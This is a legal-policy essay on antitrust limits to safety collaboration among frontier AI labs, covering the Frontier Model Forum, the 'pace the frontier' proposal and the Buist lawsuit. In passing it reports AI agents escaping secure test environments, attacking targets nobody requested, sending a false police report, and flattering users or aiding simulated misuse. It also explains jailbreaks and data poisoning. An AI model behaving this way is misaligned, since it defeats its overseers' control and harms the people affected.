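When the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, they offered no replacement. They told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions, according to Mondaq's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*. A large company can pay a law firm to do that before each new project, but a small safety body may avoid any exchange its lawyer is unsure about, including some lawful ones.

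On February 23, 2026, the DOJ and FTC opened an inquiry into new guidance on competitor collaboration. They asked whether guidance would be useful and what it should cover (*DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, 2026). The possible topics they listed included information sharing, algorithmic pricing and joint licensing (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026).

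In July the agencies were still working on the update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and they do not appear to have published a draft by early December. Lawyers disagree about how much this matters for AI. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued that the labs already have considerable room to cooperate through existing routes, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such cooperation needs clearer guidance.

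An association that cannot wait can still ask for a business review letter. EPRI's letter remains a useful model for drafting the request because Klein did not cite the withdrawn guidelines and based his answer on limits that another safety body could adopt.

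## Frontier AI labs: the Frontier Model Forum and the September 2026 talks

Six AI developers exchange information about security flaws and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, under an agreement similar to EPRI's program for power companies. In September 2026, three of those developers and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI became involved in a much looser discussion about whether the industry should slow down. Much of it took place in an essay, social media posts and a press briefing. Within a week, subscribers sued all four companies under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

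### What the Forum's members share

All of the Forum's member companies signed the agreement in March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. An issue brief from about a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, names the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

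- weaknesses in AI models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in the data a model learns from);
- threats to the models, including the people trying to break in and the methods they use;
- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human direction.

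The Forum had already tried something similar on a small scale. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes how the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats. This carried little legal risk because the companies had already published the findings.

The first two categories are close to what EPRI's members shared. A company that learns of a jailbreak can defend its own model but learns almost nothing about a competitor's prices or next release. Capabilities of concern are more sensitive. A lab might warn the others that a model it is still testing can break into a bank's network without help. The others need to know because their own models may soon be able to do the same, but they also learn that a stronger product is coming and roughly how far along it is. EPRI mostly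 avoided this problem because its members bought the equipment they discussed, while several of the Forum's members make competing models.

The Forum also limits what recipients may do with the information. The brief lists nine permitted uses, all of which must serve safety or security, including detecting threats, testing models, planning for incidents and training a model to fix a known safety gap. This is a useful addition to EPRI's limits, which mostly covered what members could discuss and decide, but it is harder to check. A researcher who hears about a competitor's model through the Forum may help plan her own company's next model a month later, and she can't forget what she heard. The brief does not explain whether members separate the staff who receive Forum information from those who plan new models.

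The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. According to the brief, the exchange led to "concrete" improvements at member companies. Neither document describes any of these improvements or gives the number of reports, so an outsider can't tell whether members share information daily or a few times a year.

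Members have also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could have a harmless or harmful purpose. For example, a question about growing a virus might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. This work goes further than sharing warnings because it could influence which questions competing products will answer. One company might win drug-industry customers by refusing fewer legitimate questions, while another might win schools by refusing more. A shared dataset lets each company test its own model and then decide how often it should refuse. An agreement on refusal rates would be closer to the German car makers' agreement on AdBlue tanks, though nothing in the Forum's reports suggests that its members have made one.

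### What the Forum discloses about its legal safeguards

In its 2025 announcement, the Forum credited members' lawyers with helping to define the scope of the exchange and set up legal protections. A year later, it wrote that its "legal and technical infrastructure" protects intellectual property and ensures antitrust compliance. These descriptions leave out most of what a meeting protocol normally covers. Neither includes agendas, minutes or a full antitrust policy, or explains whether counsel attends discussions, who can stop one, or how long the Forum keeps its records. Neither mentions a business review letter or a government official attending.

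Some secrecy is reasonable, because a jailbreak that still works would help attackers and minutes might identify a company whose model had failed. But publishing a list of banned subjects or a rule about who takes the minutes would reveal neither. The National Mining Association publishes both kinds of rule, and the Forum could easily do the same. According to the brief, companies share less when they fear legal liability or aren't sure what they may share, and clear published rules might also help with that.

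The Forum's unpublished rules may be good, but outsiders have less information about them than they had about EPRI's promises, which appeared in a public letter from the Justice Department. Anyone who caught an EPRI member discussing its own prices or capacity could cite the specific promise it had broken.

So far only members receive the information, although the Forum's founding mandate also covers sharing with governments and other interested groups. The Forum plans a trial with other frontier AI companies and is exploring how to share with governments. Sharing with more companies would help a smaller lab that now has to find each jailbreak itself. It would also weaken any complaint that the largest labs keep useful safety information from their competitors, a complaint EPRI avoided from the start through open membership.

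### Testing each other's released models

OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated more openly in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Both published their results on August 27. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the tests would measure how the models themselves behaved.

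In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and got more wrong. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, and that every model except o3 sometimes told users what they wanted to hear.

This was a fairly safe way for competitors to work together. The models were already on the market, so the tests revealed no future products. Customers, regulators and other labs could read the results at the same time as the two companies, as with the open conference talks that the 1969 car makers' decree allowed. Because neither company promised to fix problems by a certain date or to a certain standard, each could still try to outdo the other.

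### Sharing information about model copying

In 2026 the labs also began to share information about distillation, a more commercially important subject. Distillation means training one model on a large number of another model's answers. Developers often do this with their own models, but American labs accuse Chinese companies of using fake accounts to copy theirs. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about these attempts through the Forum, and that uncertainty over antitrust law limited how much they shared.

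The labs have a real safety argument for working together against copying, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But they also lose sales to cheaper copies, so a court would have reason to look closely at what they decided together. One lab can probably lawfully tell another that a group of accounts, all paid for with the same card, sent a million nearly identical requests. But if the labs then agree not to sell to a particular Chinese company, they have organized a boycott of a competitor.

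The 2015 cyber-sharing act may not cover all of this. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that violates only a consumer term of service or licensing agreement. Stealing a password to reach a model probably falls within the definition, but paying for an account and then ignoring a ban on training competing models may not.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay posted on September 12, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow how quickly they make their models more capable. He was worried that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also described an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

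His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever the other labs did.
2. Labs in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step raises the main antitrust problem. It proposes both common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the two carry very different risks. Trade bodies routinely write common safety standards, but limits on the rate of progress would be an output restriction if competitors agreed on them among themselves. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and he acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

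Amodei argued that coordination would give the labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That reason for coordinating also makes it legally risky. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, but if they all slow down, none has to worry about that. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in the engineers' case.

Amodei wrote that it would help if the U.S. government mediated the labs' discussions or at least made them possible, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, a report for the Associated Press. He wrote that officials would not need to take part, but they would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

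Musk, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, and Google DeepMind co-founder and chair Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. On September 14, Altman wrote that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. But he did not think the company had to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence".

The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said at a briefing in Washington that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver and cited airlines as a precedent, according to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal.

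The airline comparison applies to some of what the labs might discuss. Airlines learn from one another's accidents and near misses, but they don't need to agree on how quickly to introduce better aircraft. Lehane was probably right that the three labs needed no exemption if they spent those weeks comparing tests and incidents, but they were taking a serious antitrust risk if they discussed how fast to train or release models. His reported remarks don't make clear which they discussed.

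| | Frontier Model Forum exchange | September 2026 talks |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the talks Lehane described; SpaceXAI's Musk also endorsed the essay |
| Subject | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Safety in general, with limits on the rate of progress among Amodei's proposals |
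| Stated limits | Three categories of information and nine permitted uses | None in Lehane's reported remarks |
| Legal position | The Forum states that it ensures antitrust compliance | Amodei wanted a narrow waiver; OpenAI thought none was necessary |

### The Buist lawsuit

On Friday, September 18, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for Northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the subscribers are in Florida and California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

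The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. The complaint calls the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). It relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and cites no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. The plaintiffs place most of the coordination on September 12 but allege that it began to take shape months earlier (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*).

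The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. They also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The *Noerr* doctrine would generally protect those requests anyway.

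The plaintiffs' account of an agreement is still an allegation. As of early December, the companies do not appear to have answered the complaint in court, and no judge appears to have ruled on it. None of the four immediately replied when the Associated Press asked for comment the day after the filing.

### Can companies form an agreement in public?

In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. He asked them to require a minimum ticket price at cinemas that showed their films later. The distributors largely did so, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among them, despite no direct evidence that they had discussed it with one another. It was enough that each distributor knew the manager was proposing a joint plan and then took part in it. The Buist plaintiffs can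 argue that an essay addressed to the whole industry is a similar invitation.

The Federal Trade Commission can charge a company over a public proposal to its competitors even if none of them accepts. In 2006 it charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, over a 2004 call with stock analysts. According to the commission, the company's chief executive used the call to tell its only major competitor how they could end a price war. Valassis settled. The commission brought that case under its own statute, which private plaintiffs can't use, so the Buist plaintiffs still need to prove an agreement.

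The cinema case also points to a weakness in their argument. The distributors received a request for a specific price in the Texas letter and then changed their contracts. Amodei proposed a general plan and wrote that parts of it would require the government's help. The reported replies contain no dates, limits on computing power or release schedules, so a lab leader could have agreed with the essay that the industry ought to slow down and still intended to release the next model as soon as possible.

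Lehane's statement is probably the plaintiffs' most useful evidence, because it shows that three of the four companies were also talking to one another. It doesn't show what they discussed. It also doesn't mention SpaceXAI, so the case against that company depends more on Musk's public endorsement. If SpaceXAI is found to have joined the conspiracy, it could owe the whole judgment, as could any other conspirator.

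The plaintiffs also cite the disagreement over a waiver. They argue that Amodei's request for one shows that the companies understood the legal risk, and that going ahead without it shows intent. The second argument is stronger. Careful companies ask whether a plan is legal before they carry it out, and if courts treated the question as evidence of guilt, companies would stop asking. Going ahead without a waiver could hurt the companies' defense if what they did needed an exemption. But Altman's statement also fits a company that expected to discuss only what it lawfully could.

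To survive a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs need only a plausible account of an agreement, and plaintiffs usually lack internal documents at that stage. If they succeed, they can request the agendas, messages and notes from the several weeks of talks. Good records would then help the three labs a great deal if the labs had discussed only testing and incidents.

### How a slower model could harm a subscriber

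The plaintiffs say the leading companies harm consumers by agreeing that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", because this makes a paid subscription less valuable. They seek treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

Subscribers suing the labs have an advantage over the people who breathed dirtier air in the smog case, since they buy directly from the companies they are suing. They would still have to estimate what an earlier release would have been worth to them. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, and an agreement delays by three months a new model that would have made the subscription worth $24. She loses $4 a month, or $12 in total, and trebling raises that to $36. For 10 million subscribers, the total would be $360 million. Proving the $4 and the three months would take a great deal of expert evidence, partly because no record shows when a lab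 would have released a model under more competitive pressure.

The suit also came only six days after the essay, so any agreement made that weekend had little time to slow a product down. The short interval matters less for the injunction, because a private plaintiff can seek one against a threatened loss. An injunction would normally bar the companies from carrying out the agreement but leave each free to slow down on its own.

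Separating the effect of an agreement from each company's own decisions would be hard. Fortune reported on September 26 that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. A company has good reason to stop and investigate an escape whether or not its competitors do. If OpenAI's next model arrived late, its lawyers could blame the escape, and the plaintiffs would have to show that an agreement caused at least some of the delay.

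In another case over ChatGPT, users sued Microsoft, alleging that it had undermined OpenAI by requiring it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. A federal judge in California refused to send the dispute to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That suit did not involve an alleged agreement among rival labs, so the ruling is weak evidence of whether the Buist plaintiffs will succeed.

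### The response in Washington

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation within days. On September 14 he dismissed fears of existential risk from AI as "a hoax" and asked why industry leaders wanted rules that he thought could bankrupt them. On September 19 he announced that he was forming an AI task force and would appoint an "AI czar", but gave few details. His administration also wanted American labs to stay ahead of Chinese ones, so it had little reason to help the American labs slow down.

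The White House later moved at least partway toward Amodei's first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Outside evaluators can check one lab at a time, so this step doesn't require competitors to agree on anything. A White House accord can't by itself exempt companies from the Sherman Act.

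The same problem applies to the waiver that Amodei wanted. The plaintiffs stress that there was no waiver, no exemption from Congress, and no agency requirement to coordinate. A business review letter would not have stopped this lawsuit, because it does not bind private plaintiffs. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could give the labs a defense, but only if an official sponsored the talks. The agencies' inquiry into general guidance on collaboration has been open since February, but it gave the labs nothing definite to rely on.

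An exemption from Congress would be more dependable, and two senators were already working on one. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed to let AI companies share information about:

- loss of control over AI systems;
- cyber and biological threats;
- attempts by Chinese companies to extract data.

This list closely matches what the Forum's members already share, including information about copying. As reported, it does not include the pace of development, so it would not have protected an agreement to slow down even if it had been law in September. It could have given the labs more confidence to discuss incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and such discussions offer most of the immediate safety benefit.

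The senators tried to pass the exemption in the annual defense bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on September 17 that they had secured a place for it earlier in the year. On September 15, Bloomberg cited a person familiar with the matter who said the exemption was in the bill, but Bloomberg also said any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing by the end of the year. The exemption does not appear to have become law by early December.

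Some senators opposed the idea altogether. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption to collaborate, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. The risk is real because private safety talks give companies more chances to discuss other things. But this risk is a stronger argument against a broad exemption than against one limited to technical warnings, which the 2015 act already protects in part.

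### Slowing down without an agreement

By the end of November, Amodei had turned to legislation and to steps that Anthropic could take alone. In September he had written that companies should coordinate on pace with the government's support. In the November essay he described the same step as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. He also outlined a law that would include testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

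Anthropic adopted some of these limits without waiting for other labs. It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days instead of 14.

These steps are lawful if Anthropic decided on them independently, but the Buist plaintiffs may argue that it was carrying out the alleged agreement. They could point out that a company doesn't normally give its competitors a six-week advantage unless it expects them to slow down too. Anthropic could answer that it had its own reasons, including the safety of its models and its reputation. Its share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh, so the delay may have been less of a sacrifice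 than it seemed. Internal records from before the announcement would be much better evidence of its reasons than either argument.

The labs also face legal pressure over safety. In November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California state court. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the July escape of OpenAI's agents and alleges that companies were investigating thousands of similar incidents. In one of its examples, an AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Despite its name, the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices even when they don't involve competition.

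One of the two lawsuits objects to the labs slowing down, and the other to the danger their products pose. A company could still comply with both sets of demands by making its own models safer, even if that delays their release, without agreeing with its competitors on how long to take.

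## How the standard rules would apply to a safety meeting of frontier labs

Some safety warnings are useful only if competitors hear them. The usual meeting rules assume that companies can separate these warnings from their commercial secrets. This is harder in AI, because the ability that makes a model dangerous is often one that customers will pay for. For example, a model that finds software flaws without help could be useful to a criminal, but a bank would also want to buy it.

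### Safety facts that are also commercial secrets

Sharing release dates raises the same problem as sharing capabilities. Companies that maintain browsers and operating systems need to know how long they have to fix flaws before a model that can exploit them becomes widely available. But a competitor can use the release date to time its own launch.

Even the amount of computing used to train a model can reveal a lab's plans. European and Californian laws require extra safety measures for some models based on this amount, so it could easily come up at a safety meeting. Suppose a lab mentions that its current training run will take 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A competitor that knows the lab's data center performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second can divide the first number by the second to get 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days. If the run began on June 1, it will finish in late August.

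The existing lists of banned subjects are poorly suited to a safety meeting of AI labs. The National Mining Association's ban on discussing future production would probably cover a release date but not a test score. The American Chemistry Council's ban on discussing the design of particular products would cover almost everything the labs need to talk about. A list for AI labs should name the sensitive facts directly, including planned release dates, the size of training runs, unreleased features and general performance scores. Leaving out a lab's name helps less than it would in an industry with more companies, because the lab is easier to guess.

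### An invented agenda

The meeting described here is invented, as are its findings. Four frontier labs, A to D, send staff to a meeting run by an independent safety body. They have proposed four items:

1. Lab A has found a new jailbreak that may work on everyone's models.
2. Lab B has seen a dangerous capability in a model it has not released.
3. The labs want a common threshold for deciding when a model knows too much about making viruses.
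4. Lab C suggests that all four labs delay their next training runs by three months.

The chair would work for the safety body and understand how labs test models. The body's lawyer would read the technical papers before the meeting. Each lab would send safety researchers and nobody who sets prices or decides on releases. A small lab may find this difficult, because the person who tests a model for dangers may also advise on when to release it.

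### Item 1: a new jailbreak

Lab A can share the jailbreak, the models it affects, any signs that attackers are using it, and the results of a fix. If the jailbreak worked in 62 of 100 attempts before the fix and 3 of 100 afterward, the other labs need both numbers. Lab A should leave out the names of affected customers, what the fix costs to run, and its plans for the next model.

Each lab must then decide for itself whether to use the fix and, as with refusal rates, how strict to make it.

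The minutes should describe the problem without giving readers a working jailbreak:

> Lab A reported a way around its model's safeguards (restricted file 14). Labs B and D confirmed that it works on their released models. Lab A presented a fix and test results. Each lab will decide independently what to do. Counsel stopped a question about Lab B's next release.

The rules don't make clear whether the labs could agree to keep the jailbreak secret until all of them have fixed it. This would be an agreement to restrict publicity, like the one the American car makers allegedly made about their pollution research. But publishing immediately would help attackers. Security researchers often solve this problem with a deadline. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw. A short, fixed period of secrecy seems defensible if each lab is free to fix its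 model sooner and to inform the authorities at any time.

It is also unclear whether the 2015 cyber-sharing act would protect this exchange. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) saw some merit in the argument that the act already covers relevant research shared between labs. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reads the act more narrowly, as covering traditional cybersecurity but not the new risks. Information about a jailbreak that makes an AI agent steal passwords is more likely to qualify than information about one that produces advice on biological viruses.

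### Item 2: a dangerous capability in an unreleased model

Suppose Lab B's new model took control of a simulated hospital network without human help. The other labs need to know what the model did, how Lab B tested it, and which safeguards failed. They don't need the model's name, size, training method, release date or scores on ordinary tasks.

Even with those details removed, the other labs will learn that Lab B has a powerful product coming. Lab B could reveal less by giving its test to the safety body, which would send it to all the labs and recommend that they run it on their own models soon, without disclosing whose model had failed.

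The drawback is that people are less likely to act on another test than on news that a model has taken over a network. If the danger is immediate, the body should send the full technical account. The standard rules don't specify how urgent a danger has to be, so the body should choose in advance who will decide. The minutes should record the reason for the decision, the test, and who received the warning. Lab B's name can stay in a restricted file, although a court could still order the body to produce it.

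Labs could also share information with officials, who don't compete with them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a voluntary White House framework under which developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. But the government reportedly wants models that are nearly ready to launch. If a capability appears halfway through training, Lab B would have to contact officials separately or wait months.

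Anthropic faced a version of this problem with Claude Mythos, a model that found thousands of security flaws, including some in every major operating system. Instead of releasing the model publicly, the company started Project Glasswing, which gave more than 40 organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to it so that they could find and fix flaws.

In ProMarket, a competition policy publication, Singh warned that this defensive coalition could become a front for a cartel. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser while competitors outside the coalition had to wait, and smaller security companies could lose customers to CrowdStrike, a coalition member. The partners were also sharing best practices privately. Singh wanted the Justice Department to review how long the exclusive access would last and what would stop the partners from using Mythos to improve their commercial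 products.

The best objection is that a supplier can usually choose its own customers, and that a wider release would have made it easier to misuse the model or copy its abilities. This is a good defense of Anthropic's decision to restrict access, but it doesn't cover agreements the partners might make among themselves. Singh's proposed limits on their discussions would therefore still be useful.

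### Item 3: a shared evaluation threshold

The labs can jointly design a test of whether a model helps an amateur make a dangerous virus. They can also agree on how to score it, much as the German car makers could agree on a quality standard for AdBlue. Agreeing on the score at which everyone must add safeguards carries much more antitrust risk.

Suppose the test is scored out of 100, with higher scores meaning more danger. Without an agreement, Lab A would add strong safeguards at 20 points and Lab D at 60. If they agree on 40, Lab D becomes more careful, but Lab A may become less careful because it no longer fears that a competitor will advertise a stricter limit. A published recommendation of 40 would carry less antitrust risk if each lab remained free to choose another number and tell customers about it.

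In June 2025, Justice Department official Dina Kallay warned that the department was "watching closely" for competitors that coordinate on product features, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Antitrust Division Warns About “Product-Fixing” Risk* (2025). She accepted that standards often help competition, but said companies must develop them with broad input, follow established procedures, and must not agree to use them.

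The four labs should therefore move this item from their closed meeting to an open process that includes smaller developers, customers and outside evaluators. The minutes should be public and much more detailed than those for the jailbreak item. They should include the evidence, the objections, the votes and a statement that nobody has promised to adopt the threshold.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a federal law, could reduce the legal risk. Felstead (2025) explained in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the agencies can also limit their liability to actual damages instead of treble damages. Felstead thought the act would probably cover joint work on tests that probe models for weaknesses. The act also covers organizations that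 write standards through an open and balanced process, but this protection does not extend to the companies taking part.

The act's protection for joint research depends on a contract. Writing one would be inconvenient when a lab needs to report a jailbreak urgently, but labs would have plenty of time to write one for a threshold that will take months to develop.

The rules are less clear about what happens if all four labs independently start using the recommended number. Customers might see this as evidence of a secret agreement, though companies often adopt a standard simply because it is good. Each lab should write down the reasons for its decision before it learns what the others have decided.

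### Item 4: a joint delay

Counsel should remove any item about a joint pause in training before the agenda goes out. Each lab may announce a delay it decided on alone, and the labs may jointly ask the government to require one. They should not tell one another when their next training runs will start or what would persuade them to wait, and they should not discuss how to check that everyone had stopped.

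If Lab C raises the idea anyway, the minutes might read:

> Lab C proposed that the labs jointly delay their next training runs. Counsel said the labs could not discuss this. The representatives of Labs A and D objected and left at 3:42. The chair ended the meeting.

Lab B's representative, who apparently said nothing, would have some explaining to do, especially in Europe.

If the labs agree to wait three months, a lawyer's approval and careful minutes can't make the delay lawful, because section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits the agreement itself. Accurate minutes would also help plaintiffs prove their case.

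Felstead (2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*) pointed out that a pause would need commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, all of which would also help prove that the labs had an agreement. Appeals without commitments have not worked. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked labs to pause large training runs for six months, and none did.

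The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a pause that begins when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Its developer stops work on it, other labs stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes after meeting safety conditions. Felstead assessed four versions:

| Version | What each lab promises | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing | Low, because there is no agreement |
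| Pausing agreement | To notify the other labs and pause under a joint contract | High, with a serious chance of per se treatment |
| Shared auditor | To pause when an auditor reports a failed test, under a separate contract with that auditor | Still substantial, though the labs have a better case for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | Nothing to the other labs, because the law requires the pause | None from complying with the law |

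The shared auditor is the most interesting version because it keeps the labs from negotiating directly. But a failed test at Lab B would still stop work at Lab D, and each lab would have signed up knowing that the others were signing up too.

A court might apply the rule of reason to a pause. The Supreme Court applied it to limits on televised college football in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), because sports teams need some joint rules to have a product. AI labs have a weaker argument, since they can build models without coordinating. Even under the rule of reason, the engineers' case would make it hard to defend a pause on safety grounds. Felstead suggested that a court might be more lenient with AI because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the labs. This is possible, but a lab's lawyer could not rely on it.

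Public promises are harder to judge. The Anthropic Institute wrote in 2026 that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that is close to building artificial general intelligence. Felstead thought OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing but would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it. Meeting rules don't cover statements like these. A lab would take less antitrust risk by tying a pause to its own model's test results rather than to its competitors' behavior.

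A short delay can raise the same problem. Just Security describes companies that might want to give the government more than 30 days to examine new models but fear losing sales if they do so alone. If they agreed on 90 days, they would be jointly delaying their products by two months. The simplest solution would be a law requiring the longer review.

### Smaller developers and the fear of exclusion

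A startup could be hurt by hearing about jailbreaks late and by having to pass tests that its larger competitors designed. Just Security notes that the Frontier Model Forum has no startups or smaller companies as members. The White House framework has raised similar worries, though it is not an industry agreement. Nolan reported that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed it, that the administration did not plan to publish it, and that smaller labs feared customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models.

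Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have another reason for suspicion. OpenAI and Anthropic have been warning policymakers about the risks of these models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say such warnings could lead to rules that protect the largest companies. The labs may be right about the risks, but they would also benefit from restrictions on open models.

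Vague antitrust rules can hurt small companies too. NetChoice, a trade group, argued that unclear rules burden companies unevenly and that clearer ones help smaller firms most.

The harm from excluding new labs from safety exchanges depends partly on whether they can still catch up. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) disputes the view that high fixed costs and growing stores of user data will leave the industry with one dominant company. If the paper is right, exclusion could do more damage, because some of the excluded labs might otherwise become serious competitors.

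A safety body could answer many of these complaints with a few rules:

- Send urgent warnings to every developer that can keep them secure, including nonmembers, at the same time.
- Publish the conditions for joining, give written reasons for each refusal, and let people who don't work for a member hear appeals.
- Make shared tests free and offer a cheaper version. A test that costs $500,000 to run is a minor expense for a frontier lab but would use up a tenth of a startup's $5 million budget.
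- Never require members to buy only from companies that pass a test.

ICLE, a law and economics research center, asked the agencies to confirm that the rule of reason applies to safety standards work that is open and nondiscriminatory. This confirmation would give large labs a legal reason to include smaller ones.

Wider sharing increases the chance of a leak, so the body needs security conditions. These should depend on how sensitive the information is, because a startup can store a jailbreak report safely without a round-the-clock security team. Open-weight developers would benefit less from some warnings, since they can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

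### Has antitrust fear stopped a safety exchange?

The best evidence that antitrust concerns have limited discussion among frontier labs comes from Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director. In testimony quoted by Just Security, he said that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it, "given existing antitrust concerns".

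Meserole's account is consistent with Bloomberg's April report that legal uncertainty was limiting what the labs shared about distillation, but it doesn't show that the law blocked a lawful exchange. Countering distillation could mean organizing a boycott, which a careful lawyer ought to stop members from discussing. Meserole also speaks for companies that would benefit from legal protection.

The other evidence is weaker. Just Security reports that lab employees often blame antitrust advice in off-the-record conversations, but it accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. A lab that would rather not share its findings can use antitrust law as an excuse. The Institute for Law & AI predicted in 2024 that cautious company lawyers were unlikely to allow much cooperation between ordinary employees, but a prediction doesn't show that they blocked it. Felstead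 suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only each other's released models because they feared regulators, but the labs also had an obvious commercial reason to keep unreleased models to themselves.

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission found that some companies hesitated to share cyber threat information because lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. However, the Forum's exchange and the 2025 tests show that labs can cooperate under current law. In September 2026 OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver.

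Better evidence would include a proposed exchange, the legal advice that stopped it, and what happened to the companies that never got the information. Labs seldom publish legal advice, but the Forum could publish an annual count. It might report that members had proposed 40 exchanges, of which lawyers approved 31, narrowed 7 and stopped 2. Congress could then see how large the problem is without the Forum revealing any secrets.

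### Guidance, exemptions and existing routes

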